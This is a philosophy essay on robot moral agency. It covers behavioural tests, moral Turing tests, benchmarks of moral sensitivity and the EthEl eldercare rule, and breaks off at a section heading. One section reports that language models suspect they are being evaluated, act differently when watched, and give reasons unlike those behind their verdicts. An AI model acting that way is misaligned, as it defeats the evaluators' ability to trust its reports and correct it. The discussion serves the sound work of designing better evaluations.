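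Sullins may be too pessimistic about intentionality. Gudmunsen points out that, on most theories, whether something has intentional states depends on its history, its structure or what it is made of. Researchers can investigate all of these, often more easily in a robot than in a person, because they can copy a robot's software, change one part and run it again. The difficulty of proving that humans have real intentions is therefore not a good reason to avoid looking for them in a robot.

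### Evidence of agency, or all there is to it?

Someone who says that we should judge robots by their behaviour could be making either of two claims:

- Behaviour is good evidence that something is a moral agent.
- Behaving in the right way is all there is to being a moral agent.

We can find out which claim someone accepts by asking what they would say if they opened up a well-behaved robot and found a lookup table. In an example from Block, Jones plays chess brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. His games seemed to be excellent evidence of genius. Once we learn how he chose his moves, the games are no longer evidence of his ability, although every move was as good as we thought. Someone who believed that being a chess genius is just playing brilliantly would have to say that Jones is still one.

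Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, raises the same question about TJ, an alien who arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people. Suppose TJ's appearance and behaviour meet every condition for moral agency, but we later find a brain made of gummy worms inside TJ, or shrunken humans in a miniature control room. The gummy worms needn't matter if they do what neurons do in us, but the shrunken humans would matter a great deal, because TJ would then be a telerobot.

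Sullins's defence supports the claim that behaviour is evidence of beliefs, but his tests need the stronger claim that there is nothing beyond behaviour to find out. The point about other minds is a reason to rely on behaviour, but it gives no reason to accept the stronger claim. Sullins needs that claim because he says that a robot's beliefs need not be real. If behaviour is only evidence of beliefs, then a robot with merely apparent beliefs is a case in which the evidence has misled us.

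He could solve this by making only the evidence claim. A robot that passed the tests would deserve to count as a moral agent until someone found a better explanation of its behaviour. If he keeps the stronger claim, he has to accept that the robot with the accidental table is a moral agent, with duties and rights, although nothing inside it has ever taken account of anyone's interests.

### Must a moral agent feel anything?

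Critics of behavioural tests disagree about what a well-behaved robot might lack. Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent needs two capacities. It must be able to choose its acts freely. People cannot do this if, for example, somebody has injected them with a drug that makes them uncontrollably angry. It must also know right from wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

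Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions refers to consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, summarises an earlier draft of Himma's paper, in which Himma reasons that free choice requires the capacity for conscious deliberation. Himma also argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

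The point about pride and shame shows that punishing a robot that feels nothing would be futile, but not that the robot cannot do wrong. We could still judge that it acted badly, demand that it put things right, and try to get it to act differently next time. The point about deliberation is incomplete without an account of what consciousness contributes. If a robot compares the reasons for and against leaving its post and acts on the stronger ones, it seems to be deliberating, whether or not it experiences anything.

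In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes a *moral* zombie that would give to charity, keep promises and insult people just as we do, but would never feel guilt or sympathy. She argues that it could not be a moral agent, because to understand what it means to hurt someone you must know what pain feels like. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. She thinks we must have felt some pain, but not every kind, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

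The zombie poses a different challenge from the table robot because it works the same way we do. When the woman complains, something in the zombie registers that she is in pain, and this makes it move. If she laughed and said she was joking, it might stay where it was. People who step off somebody's foot don't always stop to recall what pain is like, either. So it is less obvious that the zombie lacks anything it needs to act morally.

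Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is enough, and first answers that engineers may never build a machine that fully does so. She says programmers can only give a machine proxies for moral reasons. If they wanted it to avoid causing suffering, they might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then be wrong about vaccinating children. This may well be true of some machines, but it is a prediction about their behavior, so it does not help to show that a machine that behaved perfectly would still not be a moral agent.

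Part of her case is also out of date. In 2021 she wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. People now change what language models do by giving them reasons in ordinary words, so the remaining question is whether the models respond to these *as* reasons.

Véliz worries more that people will escape blame for harm if we call their machines moral agents, a concern close to Asaro's. This is a good reason to be careful with the label. But it concerns the consequences of using the label inaccurately, so we cannot use it to decide whether the label is inaccurate.

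### States inside the robot

Gudmunsen's proposal would exclude the table robot without excluding the zombie. It uses a distinction from Thomas Powers. A system has *external* intentionality if ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour well, and *internal* intentionality if it contains states that make those explanations work. Sullins requires only the external kind. Gudmunsen argues that if internal intentional states exist, a moral agent plausibly needs them, because a system without the right inner mechanism may be unable to respond adequately to moral reasons.

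When a human lifeguard comes to believe that a girl cannot swim, she watches the girl, keeps her out of the deep end and talks to her brother. That one belief, together with a desire to keep the girl safe, produces all these actions. If the lifeguard learns that the girl is a strong swimmer, she stops all of them. The table robot has a separate entry for each situation, and somebody could change what it does at the deep end without changing anything else, so nothing in it functions as a belief that the girl cannot swim.

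Gudmunsen is a functionalist about intentional states, which means that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, could therefore satisfy the condition with a brain made of entirely different materials from a human one.

Gudmunsen also gives a tactical reason for adopting the condition. Suppose scientists found that internal intentional states occur only in biological systems. People who had said that external intentionality was enough would then struggle to argue that robots can truly respond to reasons, while people who had already identified beliefs by their function would be able to reply. But this shows only that functionalism would be convenient for defenders of robot agency, which is a poor reason to think it true.

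It is unclear how demanding the condition is. In 2023 Gudmunsen thought that many artificial agents already had the right functional states. Semler, however, argued in a January 2025 thesis that the AI systems of the time had no mental states, whether we judge by how well we can interpret them or by what they represent internally. Both take a broadly functional approach, but they seem to disagree about how much a state must do to count as a belief and about what particular machines can do, so newer machines might change the answer.

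### Real capacities without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a robot could be a moral agent without having conscious experiences. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, and examines four capacities that this requires.

- *Action.* To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. But believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.
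- *Moral concepts.* People can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it. A robot could likewise know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain affects what people do, without knowing how it feels.
- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* The agent has to notice what matters morally, count it as a reason, and act differently when the reasons are different. Someone whose quickest way home would injure a bystander has to notice the bystander and count the injury against going that way. Feelings often help people to do this, but they can also mislead them.
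- *Moral understanding.* The agent has to be able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in its own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Semler thinks that these are abilities to reason and to apply concepts, and that none of them requires a feeling.

Véliz's objection applies most strongly to moral understanding. Semler replies that experience contributes less to it than we tend to think. Someone who has been sad does not thereby understand depression, and we can know that hurting an octopus is wrong without any idea what its pain is like. But everyone in these examples has felt *something*, which is all Véliz requires. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since nobody has found a being with moral understanding and no experience. She falls back on arguing that those who insist on experience must explain what it adds. This is a reasonable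 demand, but they may be able to meet it.

Psychopaths don't settle the matter. Véliz argues they are often intelligent but cannot appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler suggests they may understand morality and simply be bad moral agents, or that their problem may be poor rational control of their behaviour. Psychopaths are also not clear examples of people without experience, though Véliz thinks they may feel less pain than others do.

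Semler describes Sullins's criteria, together with those of Floridi and Sanders, as "highly revisionary", and says that anyone who leaves out the usual capacities has to justify doing so. This is slightly unfair to Sullins, because his tests of intentionality and responsibility partly overlap with her four capacities. But she requires the capacities to be real, whereas he accepts their appearance. Someone can therefore agree with Sullins that a moral agent need not be conscious and still think that his tests are too easy to pass.

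The table shows how the positions differ, assuming that each system is autonomous and behaves well.

| System | Inner states that work as beliefs and desires? | Experiences? | Who could accept it as a moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with an accidental table | No | No | Sullins |
| Moral zombie | Yes | No | Sullins, Gudmunsen and Semler |
| Human lifeguard | Yes | Yes | All of them, including Himma and Véliz |

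Semler's place in the table depends on how she understands belief. She says that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness, and one theory she mentions ascribes beliefs to anything that behaves in the right pattern. On that theory, the accidental table robot has beliefs. It would also seem to explain itself and to act differently when the reasons changed. To exclude it, she needs something like Gudmunsen's internal condition. She already goes some way towards this by saying that a moral agent's states must be available to its memory and reasoning, and that someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it.

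### In defence of appearances

Coeckelbergh thinks that searching for inner states is a mistake. In everyday life, he says, we hold colleagues responsible based on how they appear to us, without first investigating whether they have free will, and we do much the same with pets. He calls the agency and responsibility that we ascribe in this way *virtual*. He also thinks that some ways of judging from appearances are better than others. A court, for example, judges better if it carefully reconstructs the crime and tries to imagine the positions of the criminal and the victim.

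The example of the courts helps him show that behaviour is evidence of agency, but not that behaviour is all there is to agency. Judges and juries have to rely on outward signs, but they treat them as signs of what the defendant knew and intended. If new evidence shows that a defendant who looked guilty had no idea what was happening, we think the court made a mistake. We would not think so if appearance were all that mattered.

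Coeckelbergh leaves open whether a robot that appears to be a moral agent is one, and asks what the appearance justifies. He answers that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, for humans and dogs as well as robots. But he also holds that we always judge other people by appearances, which seems to imply that nobody should ever really blame anyone. If he allows real blame for people, he needs to say what they have that the robot lacks, a question he had hoped to avoid.

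John Danaher's *ethical behaviourism* is a more straightforward defence. In a 2020 passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Danaher allows that inner mental states exist and may be the ultimate basis of our ethical principles. He argues only that observable behaviour can give us sufficient reason to believe in that basis, whatever it is. This is clearly the evidence claim, so the accidental table robot does not refute it, but shows that behaviour could mislead us, as most evidence can.

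Danaher was writing about moral status, meaning whether a robot is something we could wrong. Gudmunsen presumes that the argument applies equally to moral agency, but it needs some changes, partly because the relevant behaviour is different. If a robot flinched and cried out when kicked, we would have some reason to think it could suffer, but no reason to think it had duties.

The consequences of a mistake are different too. If we aren't sure whether a creature can suffer, it is usually safer to assume that it can, because ignoring real suffering is worse than being needlessly kind. The same caution does not favour treating a robot as a moral agent, because doing so mistakenly could let its makers escape blame, as Véliz fears. An assessor who accepts behaviour as evidence could therefore reasonably ask for more of it before holding the lifeguard robot to account than before telling the guests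 to stop kicking it.

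## Tests meant to tell moral competence from imitation

An assessor who wants more evidence than good behaviour can test whether a robot is only imitating moral competence. No behavioural test could catch a robot whose lookup table happened, by accident, to contain the right response to every situation, including the test. But any robot that engineers could really build has a limited stock of memorised answers and habits, and a situation outside that stock may reveal whether it has anything else to go on. Researchers have mostly tried such tests on language models that answer in writing, so the results apply most directly to robots that a language model controls, and are better evidence of what such a robot would say than of what it would do.

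### The moral Turing test

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*. A judge discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Since something can talk well about morality and still behave badly, they also considered a version in which the judge reads descriptions of what the human and the machine did.

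Being indistinguishable from a human is a poor standard for a moral agent. If a lifeguard robot never lost its temper and always admitted its mistakes, the judge might recognise it as the machine, and it could improve its result by behaving worse. It might also fail for reasons unrelated to morality, such as never making a typing error. Allen and his co-authors saw the first problem and proposed a *comparative* test, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the human is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. This test doesn't penalise a machine for behaving better than a human, but a machine can now pass by impressing the judge.

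Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. One could defend it by arguing that passing is enough for moral agency, even if failing shows very little. But Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply, would pass the original version without thinking about right and wrong at all.

### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of both tests with GPT-4, then a leading language model. They gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an action was or was not wrong. Five of the actions were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and an undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers chose the best answers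 from a class of 68 students, but used the first answer GPT-4 gave.

Aharoni and colleagues first asked participants to compare the passages without telling them that a machine had written any, and only seven guessed. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on most measures. The typical participant judged GPT-4 the more intelligent writer in three more pairs than they did the student, and the more virtuous writer in one more pair. Participants did not judge GPT-4 more compassionate. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time.

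GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized its answers by their quality. Style is at least as likely an explanation, since 70% of participants said they had noticed differences in word choice, and 70% in length, and GPT-4's passages were on average a quarter longer. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style as well. The questions were also easy. Explaining why armed robbery is wrong takes little moral insight, so a model that had merely learned the usual explanations could have done just as well.

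Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used harder cases but older models, two from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants correctly identified the source of an answer 64% of the time for the less advanced model and 71% for the more advanced one. In dilemmas about harming someone with your own hands, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed with the more advanced model's answers more than with the human ones. But they generally agreed less with answers they believed had come from an AI, whoever had written them. An assessor who uses a panel should therefore hide the source of each answer, just as it helps to hide a robot's face.

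### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether language models have moral competence or only good moral performance. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026). The paper borrows the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it.

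The distinction matters because nobody can test a robot in every situation it will meet. If it does the right thing for the right reasons, we can expect it to go on doing so when the situation changes. This competence is much less than moral agency. It does not require the robot to be free of an operator's control or to feel anything, so a moral zombie could have it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a stronger kind of competence, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it.

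Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the *facsimile problem*. A model that answers a moral question well may have reasoned about it or may have reproduced a pattern from its training data. They recommend adversarial tests, with questions that the model has not seen and that imitation is likely to get wrong. Their example involves artificial insemination within a family.

*Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of cases that can help tell moral competence from imitation. A man who doesn't know he is infertile wants a child with his wife. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Both versions sound a little like incest, so a model that had only learned to condemn anything resembling incest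 would probably condemn both. But the second involves no deception or sexual pressure. People might still object to it, but anyone who understands the first case should see that the second is different.

Another difficulty is that many details interact to make an act right or wrong, which Haas and colleagues call *moral multidimensionality*. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They want evaluators to vary both the relevant and the irrelevant details within the same question. They also want evaluators to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or short answer.

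The remaining challenge is *pluralism*. Moral views differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible points of view without having a stable one of its own. If a robot gives two families different advice about looking after a grandparent, it might be respecting their values or only agreeing with whoever is speaking. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with human answers. This is attractive because we can often see that a robot has contradicted itself without knowing which of its answers was right. But a fanatic can also be consistent, so an assessor can't look only at structure.

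### The hidden car keys

Suppose a man at the hotel pool tells the lifeguard robot that he has quarrelled with his wife and hidden her car keys under a green towel, so that she can't leave. She asks the robot whether it has seen her keys. It should tell her where they are.

The assessor first changes a detail that should not matter, by making the towel blue. If the robot now tells the wife that it hasn't seen the keys, the colour may have affected its answer. One odd answer might be chance, so the assessor should run each version many times and compare how often the robot tells her where the keys are. If the colour makes no difference, that is only weak evidence of competence, since a robot that always told people where their belongings were would also give the same answer whatever the colour.

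Next the assessor changes something that matters. The man has hidden the keys because his wife has drunk four glasses of wine and intends to drive home. The robot should now refuse to say where they are, explain why, and offer to call a taxi. If it does, it is not just following a rule about returning property. But warnings about drink-driving are very common, and the robot may have reacted to the word "wine" in the same sentence as "keys". So the assessor then makes the wine alcohol-free. The table shows what three imaginary robots would do when the wife asks for her keys.

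| What the robot knows | Robot that considers the danger | Robot that reacts to the word "wine" | Robot that always returns property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple have quarrelled | Tells her | Tells her | Tells her |
| She has drunk wine and means to drive | Refuses | Refuses | Tells her |
| The wine was alcohol-free | Tells her | Refuses | Tells her |

An assessor who stopped after the second row could not tell the first two robots apart. Even the full pattern does not prove that a robot is considering the danger, because it may have learned a slightly better rule about alcohol. The assessor can also test cases in which the wife has taken a strong sleeping tablet or has just had a seizure. As the robot gets more of these cases right, a narrow rule becomes a less plausible explanation.

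The assessor could also challenge the robot's argument. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) draws on argumentation theory, which provides critical questions for each common type of argument, and predicts that an imitator will fail when someone questions the individual steps. If the robot refused because the husband said his wife was drunk, the assessor might ask why it believed a man who had just quarrelled with her. A good answer would be some evidence of competence. But people can skilfully defend a conclusion they reached for some other reason, so the robot having already checked whether she was steady on her feet would be better evidence.

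### When nobody points out what matters

The story of the car keys is only a few sentences long, and nearly every fact in it is morally important, so the robot has little need to work out which facts matter. At a real pool, it would have to pick out the same facts amid splashing, music and unrelated arguments. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this ability *moral sensitivity*, and they found that researchers hardly ever test it.

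Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They judged that only one made models pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. The rest gave models prepared cases, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of crowd-workers, though reasonable people often disagree about such cases. Only three papers tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

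In *Discerning What Matters* (2026, first released in 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested what happens without this help. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Other people, 590 in one experiment and 586 in another, then compared pairs of answers without a marking scheme and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

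The first experiment used twelve cases from earlier research, which made the relevant features fairly obvious. No model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any task. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases without morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. The table covers the first task, identifying the relevant features. Its percentages estimate how often a judge would prefer the model's answer to the ordinary person's, so 50% is a tie. They are converted here from the published scores.

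| Model | Published cases | New cases, features not pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new cases. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that their main difficulty was noticing what mattered.

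The gaps are modest, and several things may have affected them. The new cases were unfamiliar and less clearly labelled, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the decline. Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each case but took the first answer from each model, which favoured the humans. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the judges rated their answers no higher than those of ordinary people. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the judges may have been unable to recognise better answers, which would also make their ratings of the models less informative.

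The same research group has since obtained a more encouraging result with newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases, first on their own and then with an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else added as a distraction. The models often listed a different number of morally relevant features when a distraction was added, but the content of their lists stayed much the same.

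This method needs no human judges, because a program measures how similar the two lists are. But it covers only the towel in the car keys example. A model that missed the same important fact every time would score very well for stability. To show that models identify the right features in cases without distractions, the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with humans. They also asked the models to list what mattered morally, whereas a lifeguard robot has to notice a problem without being told there is one.

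Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on the unedited information a working agent would receive. For the lifeguard, this could mean several hours of video and sound from the pool in which something morally important happens once, or not at all. They also warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. So if the robot recognises that a child is being bullied in the changing room, the assessor still has to check whether it acts.

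### Leaked questions, stated reasons and suspected tests

A model's training data may already include the test. Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 96% used a fixed set of cases, and later models may have trained on cases that researchers put online, as well as on commentary about the answers. New cases avoid this only until somebody publishes them, and even a new case can resemble an old one so closely that a memorised answer fits. An assessor should therefore write new cases, keep them private, and vary their structure, not just the names and places.

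The reasons a robot gives may also differ from the ones it acted on. Many researchers now evaluate a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict, as Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *MoReBench*. But a robot could write an excellent paragraph about the danger of drink-driving when its verdict was a reaction to the word "wine". Almost half of the 69 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, and none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

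Harvard's Ash Center describes research in which models were given tragic choices between two options. The models reported that the choices were difficult but nearly always chose the same option, whereas people in earlier studies chose roughly at random when they were undecided. The researchers call the models' expressions of difficulty "crocodile tears". The models' consistency is a good reason to doubt that they were undecided, but someone can find a choice painful without being undecided. A parent who would always save the younger of two children might still find the choice agonising. A more revealing test would gradually worsen the option a model usually chooses and record when it switches. If it never switches, the difficulty it reports has no visible effect on its decision.

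A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, and one that behaves well during a test may keep doing so afterwards. But good results may show only how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

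The problem is likely to be worse for the tests that best detect imitation, because their unusual cases, such as hiding car keys from a wife who has been drinking alcohol-free wine, look like tests. An assessor can make the test cases more mundane and stage them during ordinary work. The assessor can also check the robot's logs from normal shifts for similar situations that arose naturally. If the robot reports lapses in nine out of ten staged incidents but only two out of ten comparable real ones, the staged results overstate its honesty.

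### Looking inside the model

Engineers can sometimes check a robot's stated reason by intervening on its internal states. Suppose the robot refuses to tell the wife where her keys are and says it is refusing because she has been drinking. If the engineers can find a state in its model that represents her being drunk, they can suppress that state and run the case again. If the robot now tells her where the keys are, its belief that she was drunk probably affected its decision. If it still refuses and gives the same explanation, the explanation is suspect, although the engineers may have missed another state that represents her being drunk.

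The engineers could also suppress the state that represents "this may be a test". If the robot then became less honest, the assessor would know that suspicion had been improving its results. If nothing changed, the good results would be more credible. Either finding would depend on the engineers having identified the state correctly, so they should check that it is active in obvious tests and inactive during ordinary work.

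At present, evidence about a model's internal representations can support a conclusion about a robot's competence but cannot establish it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* reports that researchers can trace causal links between these representations in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a model's verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations. Part of the difficulty is that a representation of drunkenness might affect the decision for the wrong reason. The robot might refuse to help the wife get her car keys because it has learned to avoid drunk guests, not because she could kill somebody on the road. To tell which, the engineers would have to trace the effect of her drunkenness through the model's representations of driving and injury. The assessor could then check their account against another case, in which the wife is just as drunk but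 only wants her keys to fetch a coat from the car while her sister drives.

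## A worked assessment of robots that care for old and sick people

Nursing is a good test case for Sullins because a human nurse is clearly a moral agent. If a machine took over the nurse's rounds, brought the same drugs to the same patients and called the same doctor when something went wrong, it would seem arbitrary to hold only the nurse to duties. Sullins concludes that such a machine would also be a moral agent if it passed his three tests and so understood its role, but in 2006 he thought no such machine was available.

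He did not assess any particular care robot, and the verdict on one depends heavily on how we read his tests. On a loose reading, a robot is autonomous if nobody is steering it, intentional if onlookers naturally explain its behaviour by what it wants, and responsible if it has a caring job and a program that moves it to act when a moral problem comes up. On a strict reading that humans would still pass, a robot is autonomous only if its makers have not already settled the morally important decisions. It is intentional only if a description that leaves out its intentions would miss a real pattern in its behaviour, and responsible only if we can't make sense of its behaviour without assuming that it understands what it owes to whom.

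### Paro and Pearl

Paro is a furry robot seal from Japan that moves its head and flippers and cries out when people touch or speak to it. Nursing homes use it to calm and cheer residents, many of whom have dementia. In the early 2000s, Carnegie Mellon University and its partners built Pearl, a wheeled robot that reminded older people of appointments and guided them along the corridors of a retirement home.

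Nobody steers Paro, so it is autonomous on the loose reading, as a robot vacuum is. The strict reading hardly applies, because Paro makes no morally important decisions that anyone could have settled in advance. Pearl made a few such decisions, because its reminder software had to choose when to remind people, weighing the risk that they would forget something important against the risk of annoying them or making them rely on the robot. But engineers had decided how to make this trade-off, so on the strict reading the decisions were mostly theirs.

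A resident with Paro on her lap may say that it is worried about her. An assessor could ask her to stroke it in the same way once when she is cheerful and once when she is miserable. If Paro did the same thing both times, it would be responding to the stroking and not to her mood. Perhaps we could still say that it likes being stroked, since it tends to repeat whatever it did just before someone stroked it, but that is not an intention to do good or harm.

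Robert and Linda Sparrow objected to robots like this in *In the hands of machines?* (2006), a paper on the future of aged care. They argued that a robot cannot really care about anyone, so people who feel that it does are under an illusion, and that it is wrong to offer them this in place of human company. One could reply that somebody can enjoy Paro as she would enjoy a puppet, without any false belief. An assessor faces a narrower problem, because a resident who is convinced that Paro loves her would be just as convinced if it had no intentions at all. Her conviction shows that the design works, since Paro's designers gave it large eyes and soft fur so that people would treat it as an affectionate animal.

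*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects several contributions defending research on ethical machines. Poulsen writes there that people give today's care robots a moral role much as they give one to a therapy dog, although the robot has no concern for the values of the person it looks after. The comparison overrates Paro, because a dog might bark or run to the door if a resident slid out of her chair, and Paro would not try to get help. Paro has a caring job, but nothing it does looks like an attempt to meet a duty, so it fails the responsibility test even on the loose reading.

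Pearl does better, passing all three tests on the loose reading. Nobody steered it moment by moment, people could naturally say that it wanted them to keep their appointments, and its program moved it to act when they might forget. But Pearl existed before 2006, when Sullins wrote that no machine of the required kind was available. Unless he had overlooked robots like Pearl, he must have meant something stricter than the loose reading, at least about what it takes to understand a role.

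To pass the strict tests, Pearl would have had to do something its schedule and its engineers had not provided for. For example, it might have delayed a reminder because a woman had just had bad news by phone, and come back later to see how she was.

### What a program learned from four refusals

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted to give a care robot an ethical principle as well as a schedule. With a colleague, they started from a dilemma that nurses and doctors often face. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

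Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, consider three duties: preventing harm, doing the patient good and respecting the patient's autonomy. They score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. For each duty, they then take the score of the action that ethicists think is right and subtract the score of the other action. The table shows these differences for the four cases their program learned from.

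| The patient's refusal | Right action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Believes false rumours about a drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denies having cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
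| Has resigned himself to a disfiguring growth and refuses safe surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

In the religious case, accepting the refusal scores −2 for harm and −2 for good, because the man will probably die. It scores +2 for autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again scores +2 for harm, +2 for good and −1 for autonomy, which gives the differences in the table.

Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights cannot express how the duties are related, although it would be simpler to weight each duty and add up the results. Their own cases show why. In the cancer case, trying again scores higher only if the weights for harm and good together are greater than the weight for autonomy. In the religious case, accepting scores higher only if three times the weight for autonomy is greater than four times the other two weights together, and no positive weights can satisfy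 both conditions.

They therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for general rules to fit a set of examples. The program had to find a rule that preferred the right action in all four cases and never preferred the wrong one. According to the rule it found, one action is better than another if the differences between them meet at least one of these conditions:

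- *Free choice:* autonomy is at least +3.
- *Low stakes:* harm is at least −1, good is at least −3 and autonomy is at least −1.
- *Harm:* harm is at least +1 and autonomy is at least −2.
- *Large benefit:* good is at least +3 and autonomy is at least −2.

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases on this scoring, and the rule also gave the right answers in the 14 that the program had not seen. This is encouraging, but two bioethicists and the project's own ethicist decided which answers were right, so the result shows only that the rule matches their judgement, which could itself be wrong.

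### EthEl and a refused tablet

The Andersons first used the rule to advise human health workers, then used it in EthEl, an eldercare system that decides for itself when to remind patients about medication and when to report a refusal. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a version on Nao, a humanoid robot that could find and talk to the patient, bring the medicine, and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor.

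The overseer tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm could come from missing it, how much good could come from taking it, and how long until the harm would occur or the good would be lost. The scores change as time passes. The robot issues a reminder once the rule ranks reminding above waiting, and e-mails the overseer once the rule ranks reporting above staying silent.

Suppose Mrs Reed refuses her ten o'clock tablet because she has confused it with one that once made her sick. Her refusal rests on a mistake, so it is not fully autonomous. Reporting it scores −1 for autonomy and staying silent scores +1, so the difference is −2. The table shows when the robot should report her. The patient and her scores are invented, but the conditions are the ones the program learned.

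| Situation | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m., mistaken refusal | 0 | +2 | −2 | Stay silent |
| 2 p.m., same refusal | +2 | +2 | −2 | E-mail the doctor |
| 2 p.m., but the refusal is fully her own | +2 | +2 | −3 | Stay silent |

At eleven, Mrs Reed has lost a little benefit by missing the tablet, but she has not been harmed. Reporting meets none of the four conditions. If we instead compare staying silent with reporting, the differences are 0, −2 and +2, so staying silent meets the low-stakes condition. By two o'clock some harm is likely, so reporting meets the harm condition and the robot e-mails the doctor.

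If Mrs Reed had understood exactly what the tablet was for and decided against it, staying silent would score +2 for autonomy instead of +1. The autonomy difference would then be −3, which is too low for the harm condition. Staying silent would meet the free-choice condition even if she were likely to die.

The most important number is therefore the one for autonomy, but the overseer's instructions do not include it. The robot cannot tell from the dose and the time whether Mrs Reed has made a mistake or a considered choice. Scientific American states the principle without requiring that the refusal be less than fully autonomous: the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The learned rule gives the same result if we score every refusal as less than fully autonomous. A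 robot that followed this version would report the man who refused antibiotics on religious grounds, although the program had learned from his case that a health worker should accept his decision.

### Does following a principle make EthEl a moral agent?

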